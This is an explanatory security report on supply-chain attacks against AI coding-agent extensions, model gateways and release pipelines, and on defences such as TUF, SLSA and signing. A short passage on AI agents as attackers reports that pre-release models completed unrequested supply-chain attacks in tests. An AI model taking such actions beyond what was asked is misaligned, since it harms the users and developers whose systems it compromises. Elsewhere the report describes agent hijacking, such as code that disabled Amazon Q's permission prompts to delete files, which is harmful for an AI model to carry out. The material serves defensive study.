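A strict two-person rule can leave a faulty agent running while staff look for a second approver. The simplest remedy is to make stopping an agent easier than changing it. At the shop, any one of the night staff could pause refunds, but restarting them with new settings would take two people. A malicious employee could then interrupt the service, but that usually does less damage than letting them redirect payments.

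Administrators may need wider powers in an emergency, such as a login failure that locks out most of the approvers. Companies often keep a "break-glass" account for this, with credentials that staff don't use in normal work. The account is attractive to an attacker, who may cause a small outage as an excuse to use it. Its use should immediately alert people outside the administrator's team, and its rights should expire after a short time. It should have no power over the log or those alerts. Afterwards, someone who did not use the account should compare the agent's configuration with the approved version and replace the credentials.

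Splitting the credentials between two people protects against a single malicious employee, but both must be reachable at night. The company should rehearse the procedure, because staff who discover during an incident that it doesn't work will look for a way around it.

### Collusion and small teams

A k-of-n rule cannot stop k people who agree to cheat. Choosing approvers from different departments makes collusion harder, especially if their interests differ. A finance manager who has to explain missing money is a better second approver for changes to the refund limit than another developer on the same team. Requiring more approvers may help little if they share a manager, since they may all approve what that manager tells them to.

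Internal approval also does not protect customers from a company's leadership. AI Futures Project's *Make The Prompt Public* describes scepticism about xAI repeatedly blaming a rogue employee. No public evidence shows that management ordered either change to Grok, and Babuschkin said Musk had no part in the February one. But outsiders could not have determined whether management was responsible by learning that xAI required two approvals. They would have needed evidence that the company couldn't produce at will, such as attestation reports checked against a public list.

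In a team of two, requiring both people to approve a change gives good protection but blocks changes whenever either is away, which happens 36% of the time under the odds in the table. A delay is often more practical. For example, one person can propose a higher refund limit, which takes effect after 24 hours unless the other objects. The other person must be notified through a channel the proposer can't control, or the delay gives no protection.

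A business with a single administrator can still give some control to an outside party. The owner could ask the bank or payment provider to enforce a daily payment cap that takes a phone call and a waiting period to raise. An attacker who steals the administrator's session could rewrite the agent completely but take only one day's cap before the owner has a chance to notice.

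## How release pipelines and marketplaces deliver malicious agent software

The bank's cap also helps when the shop's staff are honest but a malicious change comes from outside through the update channels for the shop's servers and its developers' laptops.

### The path from source to user

A new version passes through six stages: contribution, review, build, upload with a publishing credential, distribution through a registry, and installation on the user's machine, often without a confirmation prompt. For editor extensions (add-ons that usually run with the developer's permissions), the registry is a marketplace that the editor searches directly.

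Between July 2025 and October 2026, attackers broke this path in four different places.

| Stage | What should happen | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution | Only trusted people can add code to the project's repository | Nx Console 18.95.0, May 2026 |
| Review and build | A second person approves each change before the pipeline builds it | Amazon Q 1.84.0, July 2025 |
| Publishing credential | Only the maker can upload a new version | Cline 2.3.0, February 2026 |
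| Registry or marketplace | Users receive the file that the maker uploaded | Claude Code extension 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, October 2026 |
| Automatic update | Users get fixes quickly | No separate failure, but this stage delivers a bad version as promptly as a good one |

The earlier the failure occurs in the release process, the more the malicious code looks like the maker's own work. In the first two rows, the attackers got their code into the project's official repository. In the marketplace case, the maker's repository and release were not compromised, and only the copy that users downloaded was malicious.

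### A developer's stolen account

Nx Console is an extension for users of the Nx build tool. It runs in the same editors as coding agents and can read many of the same files, though it isn't an AI agent itself. On 18 May 2026, a malicious version was available in Microsoft's Visual Studio Code Marketplace for 11 minutes, from 2:36 to 2:47 p.m. Central European Summer Time.

According to The Hacker News, the maintainers traced the release to one of their developers, whose machine an attacker had compromised in an earlier incident that leaked the developer's GitHub credentials. The attacker used those credentials to place malware in Nx's official repository. When somebody opened a workspace, the malicious extension fetched the malware within seconds. A security team watching for downloads from unfamiliar addresses would have seen only a request to Nx's official repository.

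The malware collected secrets from the password manager 1Password, Claude Code's configuration, and developers' GitHub, npm and AWS accounts. On Macs it also installed a backdoor. The Hacker News does not explain how a GitHub credential let the attacker publish in Microsoft's marketplace. In many projects the pipeline publishes whatever reaches a certain branch, so write access to the repository can be enough to publish.

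The Nx team acknowledged that the attack had compromised "a few users", though even one could have been serious. On 20 May, GitHub confirmed that a poisoned editor extension on an employee's machine had given attackers access to its internal source code. The extension was probably the bad version of Nx Console, since Sophos's advice after the breach concerns that version. Phoenix Security's *GitHub Internal Repository Breach via Poisoned VS Code Extension (May 2026)* (2026) puts the number of repositories at roughly 3,800. StepSecurity attributes the breach to the group TeamPCP, which tried to sell the data.

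The maintainers suspended the developer's credentials and told users to install version 18.100.0 or later. Users also had to stop the malware's processes, delete its files and replace every credential the machine could reach. Sophos advises companies to search their audit logs for signs that somebody copied repositories in bulk.

### A change that nobody had to approve

In July 2025, an outsider got malicious code into the public repository of the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, AWS's coding assistant. AWS shipped the code in version 1.84.0 on 17 July. The company traced the failure to an access token in its build service that had more permissions than it needed. The attacker used the token to commit the code directly, without having to deceive a reviewer, and the next release included it automatically.

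The code was meant to start Amazon Q's command-line agent with its permission prompts turned off, then instruct it to delete the user's files and cloud resources. A scanner that looks for known malware might well have missed the attack, because the destructive instructions were in plain English and the user's own trusted agent would have carried them out.

AWS said in its security bulletin that users had received the code but that a syntax error stopped it from running or changing anything in customers' environments. BleepingComputer, however, mentioned reports that the code did run but did no harm. The person who claimed responsibility told 404 Media that they had made the code defective on purpose, to warn Amazon about its security.

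These accounts agree that the release did no known damage but differ on how close it came to doing some. If the attacker broke the code deliberately, a working version would have gone out the same way, and if the error was an accident, AWS was lucky. Either way, AWS's own safeguards did not stop the release, and the extension had nearly a million installations.

AWS warned users publicly on 23 July, six days after the release. It revoked and replaced the credentials, removed the code from the repository, and told users to update to version 1.85.0. Narrowing the token's permissions was probably the most important fix, since any other change made with that token would also have skipped review.

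### A stolen publishing token

A registry accepts an upload from anyone who holds a valid publishing token, whether or not the developer's pipeline built the package. On 17 February 2026, an attacker used a stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program for Cline, an open-source coding agent, to npm. Reviewing Cline's source code would not necessarily have revealed the attack, because the attacker needed to alter only the package.

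The Hacker News reports that the bad version was available for about eight hours, from 3:26 to 11:30 a.m. Pacific time, and that users downloaded it roughly 4,000 times. The only thing it did differently was install OpenClaw, a separate agent program unrelated to Cline. Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations the same day. The incident did not affect Cline's extensions for Visual Studio Code and JetBrains editors.

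Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw is legitimate software and the package did not start the background service through which it operates. That rating seems to describe the damage fairly, but the attacker could have used the same token to deliver the malware from Nx Console. Affected companies also had an agent on their machines that none of their staff had approved, and updating Cline would not necessarily remove it.

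An automated agent that handled Cline's issue reports had exposed the project's release credentials. Adnan Khan, the researcher who found the weakness, pointed out that the credentials for nightly test builds gave the same access as those for full releases. Projects tend to guard test builds less carefully, so separate credentials with less access for those builds would limit what a thief could publish.

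Cline's maintainers released version 2.4.0, marked 2.3.0 as a version to avoid and revoked the token. They also changed their publishing method so that the registry can verify the release pipeline itself instead of relying on a stored token. Plate adds that maintainers who make this change should also switch off uploads with older tokens, because a forgotten token would otherwise still work.

The harm a compromised publishing account can do depends on how many packages it can publish. SANS Internet Storm Center describes one such account that published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages on 19 May 2026, in a later wave of the worm that had already hit the TanStack libraries. Three security firms independently reached the same totals.

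### A tampered copy in Cursor's marketplace

In October 2026, attackers targeted Claude Code users by putting altered copies of Anthropic's extension in the cache (a store of ready-to-serve files) that Cursor's marketplace used to supply its users. They didn't need Anthropic's repository or its publishing credential to do this. The copies were available on 29 October from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, roughly 11 hours.

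The macOS security firm Phorion analysed the altered extension. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor*, the malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the file. It added the attacker's key to the list of keys accepted for logins over SSH, a standard method of remote access. It then connected to the attacker's server, giving the attacker access to the machine, and retried about every 60 seconds if the connection failed.

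The code also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or cloud keys. Calum Hall, Phorion's chief executive, noted that an attacker could use the names alone to decide which machines to go after first.

Mistakes in the malware limited the damage. On many Macs, a faulty check skipped the step that turns on remote login, and on most Windows and Mac machines that step required administrator rights the extension lacked. Hall warned against relying on these failures, because the key would work on any Mac where remote login was already on or the user turned it on later. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) adds that on machines where the remote login failed, the malware still planted its key and start-up scripts and sent its report.

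Cursor says the attack reached no more than 5,000 users. Le Monde Informatique's *Cursor : une clé volée chez Fireworks AI à l’origine d’une cyberattaque* (2026) points out that this is a count of possible deliveries, not confirmed infections. Cursor's first notice named only version 2.1.313, and the company later added 2.1.312, so developers running 2.1.312 who checked only the first notice might have wrongly concluded that their machines were safe.

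Cursor removed the altered copies and took its whole marketplace offline while it looked for others. It found none, replaced its keys and rebuilt the marketplace. The attacker's hosting company shut down the server, which cut off the remote access and the reports.

Ax Sharma of Manifold Security observed that checking the publisher's name does not help when the publisher is real. The altered copy appeared under Anthropic's own extension identifier, in the marketplace that Cursor's users were supposed to use. Sharma recommends watching what extensions do, since a coding extension ordinarily has no reason to add a remote login key.

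### How a read-only key led to the marketplace

Cursor published its findings on the cause on 13 November. They begin at Fireworks AI, a supplier that Cursor used to train and run models, and proceed in four steps:

1. An attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks and that, according to Cursor, Fireworks had exposed.
2. The key could only read, but the storage area it opened held records of coding-agent sessions, mostly from 2025. Some contained customers' credentials in plain text.
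3. With credentials from those records, the attacker entered several online services that Cursor's staff used, and copied old source code, support messages and more credentials.
4. One of the stolen credentials could write to the marketplace's cache.

Cursor's monitoring detected unauthorised activity, and the company revoked the Fireworks key. By then, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cursor violato*, the attackers had a credential that let them publish extensions. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* dates the last malicious activity Cursor detected to 1 November, three days after the altered copies appeared.

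This account comes from Cursor, which has an interest in tracing the breach to someone else. Fireworks has confirmed part of it. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that Fireworks admitted to two October breaches and that the thieves took customers' secrets. But the attack also depended on conditions at Cursor, where session records contained unmasked credentials and a single credential was enough to cache a file that did not match Anthropic's release.

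Cursor has since moved its model traffic away from Fireworks and cut the supplier's access to shared data. Changing suppliers alone would not prevent a repeat, because an attacker who stole another credential with the same rights could alter the cache again. Rebuilding the marketplace may have fixed this, but Cursor mentions only the rebuilding and the replaced credentials in its public summary.

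### The dispute over Open VSX

Phorion reported finding the bad version on Open VSX, a public marketplace that the Eclipse Foundation runs. If that were right, the attack would have reached well beyond Cursor. Microsoft reserves its own marketplace for its own products, so Windsurf and other editors built on Visual Studio Code's open-source code also rely on Open VSX.

Sharma disputed this the day after the attack, and Cursor's later findings support him. Cursor concluded that the attack compromised neither Open VSX nor Anthropic's legitimate extension (Rojas, 2026, *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*). This conclusion is fairly credible because Cursor blamed its own cache when blaming Open VSX would have been convenient. Microsoft separately said that its marketplace and Anthropic's npm package were clean.

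The way Cursor supplies extensions may have misled Phorion. Cursor draws on Open VSX but serves its users cached copies, so someone who downloaded the altered file through Cursor could easily have assumed it came from the original source. Nobody has publicly confirmed that this happened.

### Exposure times and reach

News reports tend to give one large number for each incident, but the numbers count different things.

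| Release | Time exposed | Figure | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q 1.84.0 | Six days until the public warning | Nearly 1 million | All installations of the extension |
| Cline 2.3.0 | About 8 hours | About 4,000 | Downloads of the bad version |
| Nx Console 18.95.0 | 11 minutes | 2.2 million | All installations of the extension |
| Claude Code extension 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 | About 11 hours | At most 5,000 | Users who requested the bad versions |

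Nx Console has the largest figure in the table and the shortest exposure. At the bad Cline release's download rate, an 11-minute exposure would have produced about 90 downloads. Yet Nx Console probably led to the most serious known theft in the table, because one of the affected machines seems to have belonged to a GitHub employee. The harm depends more on what a victim's machine can access than on the number of victims, and a company can estimate that access in advance by listing the credentials on its developers' laptops.

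An 11-minute exposure is also too short for people to warn users. Someone has to notice the bad version, convince the marketplace and reach the users, while automatic updates keep installing it. Sharma says that agents and automatic updates increasingly install such software without a human decision. Turning off automatic updates would also hold back security fixes, so one compromise is a short delay before each update.

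Withdrawing a bad version stops new installations but doesn't repair the machines that already have it. Nx Console's malware and the altered Claude Code extension both left behind programs that kept working after the user removed the extension. In the Claude Code case, Cursor advised users to isolate affected machines, consider rebuilding them, and replace their credentials from a different computer. If a developer at the shop had the bad extension, they would have to assume that the attacker could use the developer's login to the refund agent's repository, and a colleague would have to check every change made under the developer's name since the installation.

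### AI agents as attackers

Some attackers now use AI agents for this work. *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) lists Fireworks first among nine platforms that disclosed breaches in October 2026, and describes a series of attacks carried out with agents. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) mentions a group aligned with the Chinese state that used an agent framework called ARTEX to try to compromise software suppliers. Both articles come from Wiz, which sells cloud security.

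Models have also attacked supply chains during tests. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, had completed an unrequested supply-chain attack in 29.2% of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated runs. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure in July that a malicious package from its model Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems during misconfigured evaluations.

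### A compromised model gateway

A malicious model gateway can affect every agent that sends requests through it, whereas a malicious extension affects the machines that install it. LiteLLM is a widely used gateway that gives software access to models from different suppliers and helps limit their cost. TeamPCP, the group that StepSecurity blames for the GitHub breach, targeted LiteLLM in March 2026. Thoughtworks' *Attackers are targeting the AI tools that produce our software* reports that the group also hit Trivy, a security scanner, and that in each case the attackers used stolen credentials within hours and then explored the victims' cloud accounts.

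The attackers apparently wanted credentials, and Thoughtworks does not mention any agents that they redirected. But an attacker who controlled a gateway could redirect agents. Suppose the shop's forty refund agents and its developers' coding agents all share one gateway. Each agent requests a model by a short name, such as "refund-model". The gateway's settings map that name to a specific supplier's model, and the gateway adds the supplier's access key. Some gateways also forward tool calls and control which agents may use which MCP servers.

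This arrangement has real advantages. The shop can set spending limits in one place, and a compromised agent can't reveal a supplier's key that it never had. But the gateway also combines several parts of the control plane that the shop might otherwise keep apart. An attacker who controlled it could:

- send requests to a weaker or altered model while every agent's settings still showed the approved name;
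- change a model's reply so that the agent requested a refund the model had not proposed;
- offer the agents a new tool, or remove a guardrail that the gateway applies;
- read every customer message on its way to the model.

The shop's digest checks would all pass, and the agents would be unlikely to notice because everything they receive from the model comes through the gateway.

The shop should therefore treat the gateway as part of each agent that uses it, keep it on an approved version, and require a second person to approve changes to its settings. It should also keep the payment service's key out of the gateway. The payment service's $200 limit would still cap any refund that an altered reply led an agent to request. To find redirected requests, the shop can compare its agents' count of model calls with the usage on the model supplier's bill. If the agents made 10,000 calls and the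 supplier charged for 7,000, the shop should investigate the 3,000 calls missing from the bill.

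## What signed updates and build records prove

The shop's servers can refuse any gateway or agent update that lacks its maker's signature. This check would have stopped some of the tampered releases described above, but an attacker who gets into a maker's release pipeline can often have malicious software signed.

### From the maker's key to the shop's server

Suppose the maker of the agent's software releases an update. Signing and checking it takes five steps:

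1. The maker signs the package's digest with its private key.
2. The maker uploads the package and the signature to the registry.
3. The shop's server downloads both and computes the digest again from the package it received.
4. The server checks the signature against that digest, using a public key it already has.
5. If the check succeeds, the server installs the package.

A signature check proves only that somebody able to use the private key signed these exact bytes, not that the bytes are safe. The proof also depends on where the server got the public key. If the key came from the same registry as the package, whoever controls the registry can replace the package, the signature and the key together.

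An attacker can misuse a private signing key without copying it. In 2008, someone broke into a signing system at the Linux supplier Red Hat and used it to sign several malicious versions of OpenSSH, a remote-login program. Red Hat believed that the key itself never left its special hardware. *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) treats the ability to get arbitrary files signed as equivalent to having the key. According to the paper, Red Hat also had no secure way to stop customers' machines from trusting the malicious packages. Fedora, another Linux distribution, had a break-in around the same time and sent out its replacement key in a package that it signed with the possibly compromised old one.

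### Root and targets keys in The Update Framework

Samuel and colleagues designed The Update Framework (TUF) so that a software maker could lose some of its keys without putting users at risk. TUF divides authority among four roles with separate keys. The table uses the current name "snapshot" for the role the 2010 paper called "release".

| Role | What its keys sign | What an attacker with enough of its keys can do |
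|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that clients should trust for every role | Replace the other roles' keys and deliver malicious software |
| Targets | The list of available files and their digests | Nothing immediately; malicious software also requires the snapshot and timestamp keys |
| Snapshot | The list of current targets files | Nothing without the timestamp keys |
| Timestamp | A frequent statement of which snapshot is the latest | Hide new updates for a limited time |

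The client program comes with the public root keys, so it doesn't have to trust the registry. It uses them to check the root file, takes the other roles' keys from that file, and follows the signed lists to the digest of the package it wants.

Each role can require signatures from at least k of its n keys. If the targets role requires two of three, a thief who steals one key can't sign a list that clients will accept. Once the maker notices the theft, the root key holders sign a new root file without the stolen key, and clients stop trusting that key when they receive the file. The root key holders can replace a lost root key the same way, as long as enough of the others remain. The Update Framework specification calls safe recovery nearly impossible if a thief gets enough root keys to sign alone, and says it is safest in that case to assume that attackers have taken over users' machines.

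Makers therefore need to keep the root keys offline. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* points out that these keys are needed so rarely that their owners can make them very inconvenient to use. Samuel and colleagues recommend requiring several signatures for both the root and targets roles, even in a small project with only two keys for each. They also warn that several keys on one computer give no more protection than a single key.

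The table makes the theft of targets keys look less serious than it often is. Many makers let servers sign the snapshot and timestamp files automatically, and an attacker may get the keys for those files quite easily. Samuel and colleagues acknowledge that what users install may then depend almost entirely on the targets role.

The targets role can also delegate part of its authority. In a prototype for PyPI, the main Python package registry, Samuel and colleagues gave each of more than 8,000 libraries its own role, so a developer could sign only their own library. The list that clients had to download was only about 460 kilobytes after compression. A similar arrangement in Cursor's marketplace should have stopped the altered Claude Code extension, because the stolen credential gave write access to the cache but not the ability to sign as Anthropic.

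TUF protects updates on their way from the maker to the user, and Samuel and colleagues explicitly assume that the maker's internal processes are secure. If a malicious change gets into a release before the maker signs it, TUF will still deliver it. The specification forbids automated signing keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. Many projects still want a pipeline to sign and publish releases without waiting for a person, and they need another way to protect that pipeline.

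### Permitted steps and short-lived identities

in-toto, an open-source framework, records how a package was made. The project's owner signs a layout, which lists the permitted steps, the keys that may carry out each one, and rules about the files going in and out. Whoever performs a step signs a record of the files' digests before and after it. The user's software then checks that an authorised key signed each record and that the files leaving one step are the same ones that enter the next.

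The refund agent's layout might require a build and then a test. If someone replaced the package after the test, the new package's digest would not match the test record. But if one machine holds the keys for both steps, an attacker on that machine can sign a complete set of false records.

Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need to store a long-lived signing key. A release job on GitHub can request an identity token, a short-lived signed statement that names the job's repository and workflow. The job creates a new key pair and sends the public key to Sigstore with the token. Sigstore checks the token and issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links the key to the workflow. The job signs the package, records the signature in a transparency log and discards the private key. A user can later check which workflow signed the package and whether the certificate was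 valid at the time.

A thief who copies the project's files after the job ends will find no signing key, but any program that gets the identity token while the job is running can obtain a certificate in the project's name.

### Provenance statements and build levels

A provenance statement is a signed record of the source and build system that produced a package. It usually has the format that in-toto defines. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard, sets three levels for the build:

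- At Level 1, the package has a provenance statement, which helps to catch mistakes but which an attacker could forge.
- At Level 2, a hosted build service produces the package and signs the statement.
- At Level 3, the service also isolates each build from other builds and keeps its signing keys out of the build's reach.

A user can refuse a package whose statement names the wrong repository. This defends well against an impostor who uploads a package under a similar name, because the impostor can't get a statement naming the real project's repository.

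SLSA doesn't assess whether a producer is honest or writes secure code, and a package's level is independent of its dependencies' levels. Version 1.2 of the standard added a separate source track, which records how each change got into the repository, including whether the project required a review.

### Six minutes at TanStack

TanStack makes open-source libraries for building websites. On 11 May 2026, between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm. traeai's *Postmortem* reproduces the account that TanStack's founder, Tanner Linsley, wrote the same day. The attacker didn't steal an npm password or token, and never had permission to change TanStack's repository.

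The attacker began preparing the day before. They made a fork (a personal copy of the repository), gave it an unrelated name to make it harder to find, and added a malicious program in a commit under Claude's name. On the morning of 11 May, they opened a pull request and presented it as a simplification of part of the code.

TanStack's ordinary test workflow needed a maintainer's approval to run and never got it. A second workflow, which measured how a change affected the packages' size, started at once because its GitHub trigger, pull_request_target, doesn't require approval for newcomers. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* warns that workflows with this trigger run with the trust normally reserved for a project's collaborators. The size workflow built the code from the pull request and so ran the attacker's program.

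Whoever wrote that workflow had seen the danger and tried to give the build read-only permissions. But those permissions did not apply to GitHub's cache, where workflows save downloaded components to speed up later runs. The malicious program altered the components, and at 11:29 the workflow saved them in the cache that TanStack's release workflow also used. Two minutes later, the attacker edited the pull request to show no changed files, closed it and deleted the branch.

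Nearly eight hours later, at 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release workflow. The workflow loaded the altered components from the cache, and their code took the identity token from the memory of the program running the job. The attacker's code then used this token to upload the first malicious versions directly to npm. TanStack's own publishing step never ran, because the tests had failed. Another merge had started a second release run a minute after the first, and the attacker's code published the second batch during that run in the same way.

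The release workflow's file never changed, so Hossen's single-file check would have accepted it. A digest of every file in the authority set would also have missed the attack, because the cache was outside the repository. The cache entry's label contained a digest only of the file that listed the dependencies, so anyone able to save an entry could put different content under the expected label. GitHub was therefore identifying the components by name, much as Cursor had once identified MCP servers.

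### Theft, spread and discovery

Anyone who installed an affected version ran a program that collected cloud keys, GitHub and npm tokens, and SSH keys. OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) reports that part of the malware came from an address in TanStack's own repository. GitHub makes commits from any fork available through the original project's address, so the attacker only had to push the file to a fork. A company that allowed downloads only from well-known repositories would not have blocked this download.

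The malware also looked for other packages that the victim maintained, then published infected versions of them. SLSA counts more than 170 affected packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. NewMaxx's *Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (2026) lists Mistral's client libraries on npm and PyPI, as well as guardrails-ai, a library for building guardrails. A company could therefore have exposed its agent's credentials by updating a safety component.

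Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was among the victims of the supply chain attack on TanStack. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that investigators from the security firm Mandiant found no evidence of tampering with the code Grafana Labs delivers to users. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* reports that the security company Socket suspects TeamPCP of carrying out the attack.

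TanStack had no alerts set up for its own releases and learned of the attack from an outside researcher. It says the attack was discovered within about 20 minutes, but its timeline suggests closer to half an hour. It also credits different researchers in different places. The first public warning listed only 14 of the 42 affected packages. TanStack couldn't withdraw most of the bad versions itself because npm doesn't allow this when other packages depend on them. It had to ask npm's staff to remove the files, and people could still install them in the meantime.

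TanStack also admits it was somewhat lucky that the malware broke the project's tests, which made the attack conspicuous. A more careful attacker might have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

### The claim of "valid Build Level 3"

The malicious packages had cryptographically valid provenance statements that correctly named the repository, workflow and branch. Several reports went further and called them valid SLSA Build Level 3 statements, which would mean that the standard's highest build level had failed to stop the attack.

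SLSA replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and that the build service had broken three of the rules for Level 3:

- One build must not be able to put false entries in a cache that another build uses.
- A build must not have access to the service's secrets, including the key or identity that signs the statement.
- One build must not be able to influence the environment of a later build.

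SLSA is right on this point, though it has an obvious interest in defending its own standard. The rules predate the attack, and the first rule describes almost exactly what happened to TanStack's cache. The statements were genuine Level 2 statements, and the mistake in the reports seems to have been treating a valid signature as proof that the build service met the higher level.

This does little to help someone who installed a package that evening. Users could have required a Level 3 builder, but that would also have blocked TanStack's legitimate releases, which came from the same build service. Publishers have to reach Level 3 before users can require it without losing legitimate releases. On GitHub, publishers can do this by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, although users then have to trust whoever controls it.

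Isolation also solves only part of the problem. SLSA explicitly excludes the unsafe trigger from its scope, and a stranger who can run code with a project's permissions may find other credentials to steal.

### Other checks on a build

Requiring the expected builder and repository would not have helped, because both were correct. SLSA suggests watching for packages published during a failed run, which would have exposed both batches within minutes. This check is easy and worth doing, but it works only if the attacker again publishes during a run that fails.

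Independent rebuilding is a stronger check. A second organisation builds the package from the same source on its own machines, where the altered cache would have had no effect. If honest builds always produce identical files, any difference between the two packages is a reason to stop the release. Many builds don't yet produce identical files, and rebuilding doesn't catch malicious code that is already in the source, because both packages will contain it.

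A small company can't examine all this evidence for every component. SLSA addresses this with a verification summary, in which an organisation the company trusts checks the statements and signs a single verdict. The company's servers would then need to check only that signature, but an attacker who controlled the verifier could approve any component.

According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack removed the unsafe trigger, turned off its caches and planned to let only core maintainers change workflows. GitHub made two changes that also protect other projects. On 18 June, it made its standard download step refuse the most common form of the unsafe pattern (GitHub, 2026), but a workflow can still fetch and run a stranger's code by other means. trackr.live's *A Fork PR Poisoned the pnpm Cache Your Release Workflow Trusted* reports that, since 26 June, workflows that outsiders can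 trigger can read the main branch's cache but not write to it. This should block the route from the pull request to the release workflow, even in projects whose maintainers haven't heard of the problem.

### Signed prompts, tool definitions and workflows

A signature works on any sequence of bytes, so the shop can sign its prompt just as it can sign a package. TUF doesn't distinguish between programs and text files. One signed targets list could include the refund agent's workflow, prompt, tool list, guardrail settings and spending limit.

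Delegation would let the shop have support managers sign the prompt and finance staff sign the spending limit. A developer with full write access to the repository would then still need a signature from finance to change the limit from $200 to $2,000. The agent's software has to check the signatures whenever it loads the files and refuse to start if one is missing. It should also check that the files belong to the same release, because an attacker could otherwise combine a new prompt with an old limit, each with a valid signature.

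Tool definitions arrive over the network as structured data, and two copies with the same meaning can differ in spacing or order. A tool's supplier and users would therefore have to agree on one standard form before signing, like the one TUF uses for its own files.

If the delivery company signed the parcel tracker's descriptions, the shop could detect an outsider who took over the server but not the signing key. Signing would also help with the server moves that Kraishan found in the MCP registry, where a client can't tell a migration from a takeover. The company could sign its new address with its old key.

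A dishonest supplier can sign a malicious description as easily as a good one, so a signature would not have exposed the Deadbugz server. The shop would still have to compare each description with the one it approved.

The agent products in earlier sections mostly rely on other mechanisms, such as Codex's hook digests, Cursor's new approval requests and Amazon Bedrock's fixed versions. These help to control changes after approval, but they don't show who wrote the content. AWS customers can set Lambda to reject function code without a signature from an approved source, which would protect the tools behind a Bedrock agent from someone whose only permission is UpdateFunctionCode. A company that wants a similar signature check for its prompts in 2026 will probably have to build it itself.

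### Five incidents and four checks

The table shows whether each check would have stopped the malicious release if it had been mandatory. "Human review" means a second person must approve every source change before release. SLSA's analysis supports the two answers marked with its name, and the others are inferences from the published accounts.

| Release | Publisher's signature | Required provenance statement | Isolated build | Human review |
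|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q 1.84.0 | No, AWS would have signed it | No, it came from the official repository | No, the source was already malicious | Probably, if the build service's token could not bypass it |
| Cline 2.3.0 | Yes, if the thief had no access to the signing key | Probably, because a stolen publishing token can't produce one | Not directly, though it might have protected the token | No, the source did not have to change |
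| Nx Console 18.95.0 | Unclear, as the publishing route is unknown | Unclear, for the same reason | Probably not, as the attacker had a developer's credentials | Perhaps, if the release went through the repository |
| Claude Code extension 2.1.312 and 2.1.313 | Yes, if Cursor had checked Anthropic's signature | Yes, if the editor had compared the file's digest with the statement | No, the attacker changed the file after the build | No, for the same reason |
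| TanStack, 84 versions | No, if the release job could sign | No (SLSA) | Yes (SLSA) | No, nobody merged the malicious code |

Each check has at least one "no", depending on where the attacker got in. Signatures and provenance statements catch a file substituted after the build, isolation protects the build, and review protects the source. A project with signatures, provenance statements and build isolation but no source review would have had good protection against the Cline attack and none against the Amazon Q attack.

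For Cline, it matters most that provenance statements be mandatory. If a registry offers them but still accepts packages without them, someone with a stolen token can avoid the check by publishing a package without one. Cline later improved its security by replacing stored tokens with verification of the release pipeline, but TanStack was already using that method in May, and the attacker exploited it by running code inside the pipeline.

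A person could also approve each publication, separately from any review of the source. TanStack raised this possibility because npm let any code in the release job publish without further approval. Manual approval would slow every release, and a hurried maintainer might approve a bad one. On the evening of 11 May, however, the maintainer would have received a request to publish 42 packages from a run whose tests had just failed.

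## Rollback, frozen updates and the choice of a safe version

An attacker can also misuse a genuine release, because its signature remains valid after somebody finds a flaw in it. For example, Cursor 1.2.4 has a flaw in MCP approvals (CVE-2025-54136) that version 1.3 fixed. If a company's installer accepts any version with the maker's signature, an attacker who controls the download server can supply 1.2.4 long after the fix and then exploit the flaw.

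The shop has the same problem with version 9 of its refund workflow, which has no refund limit. If staff signed version 9 when they approved it, a signature check would still accept it.

### Attacks with genuine files

The Update Framework's *Security* describes several attacks that need no forged file. In a rollback attack, the attacker presents files older than those the client has already seen. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps presenting the files the client already has, so the client doesn't learn about new ones. A mix-and-match attack combines files that were never in the repository at the same time.

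*A Look In the Mirror* (Cappos, Samuel and colleagues, 2008) examined ten package managers, the programs that install and update software on Linux and similar systems. All ten were open to freeze attacks, and only one, Stork, checked that each new list of packages was newer than the last. An attacker needed only a mirror (a server that holds copies of the official files), not a signing key. The researchers used false credentials to obtain an official mirror from each of the five distributions they approached. They estimated that an attacker with a mirror could compromise or crash hundreds to thousands of machines a week.

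The attacker's choice of old versions depended on what the distribution signed. YUM relied on signatures on individual packages, so a mirror could offer any mix of old ones. APT relied on a signature over one file that covered the whole repository, so an attacker had to serve the entire repository as it stood on one past date. This prevented mix-and-match attacks but not rollback, because APT did not compare the file's date with that of the previous file. As the University of Arizona's *Attacks on Package Managers* explains, the client could verify that its distribution had signed the list but could not detect that the list was old.

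Most of the package managers would not replace an installed package with an older one, so rollback mainly threatened new installations. Cappos and colleagues recommended adding an expiry time and a date that the client compares with the last one it saw.

### Version numbers and expiry times

TUF uses both ideas. Its snapshot file lists the current version number of every targets file, which prevents mix-and-match attacks. Its timestamp file is much smaller and contains the version number and digest of the current snapshot file. An automated process re-signs the timestamp file at short intervals. The client keeps the last copy it accepted of each file.

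Suppose the shop's server last accepted version 41 of the timestamp file, and each version is valid for one day.

| Timestamp file the server receives | What the server should do |
|---|---|
| Version 40 | Refuse it and report a possible rollback attack |
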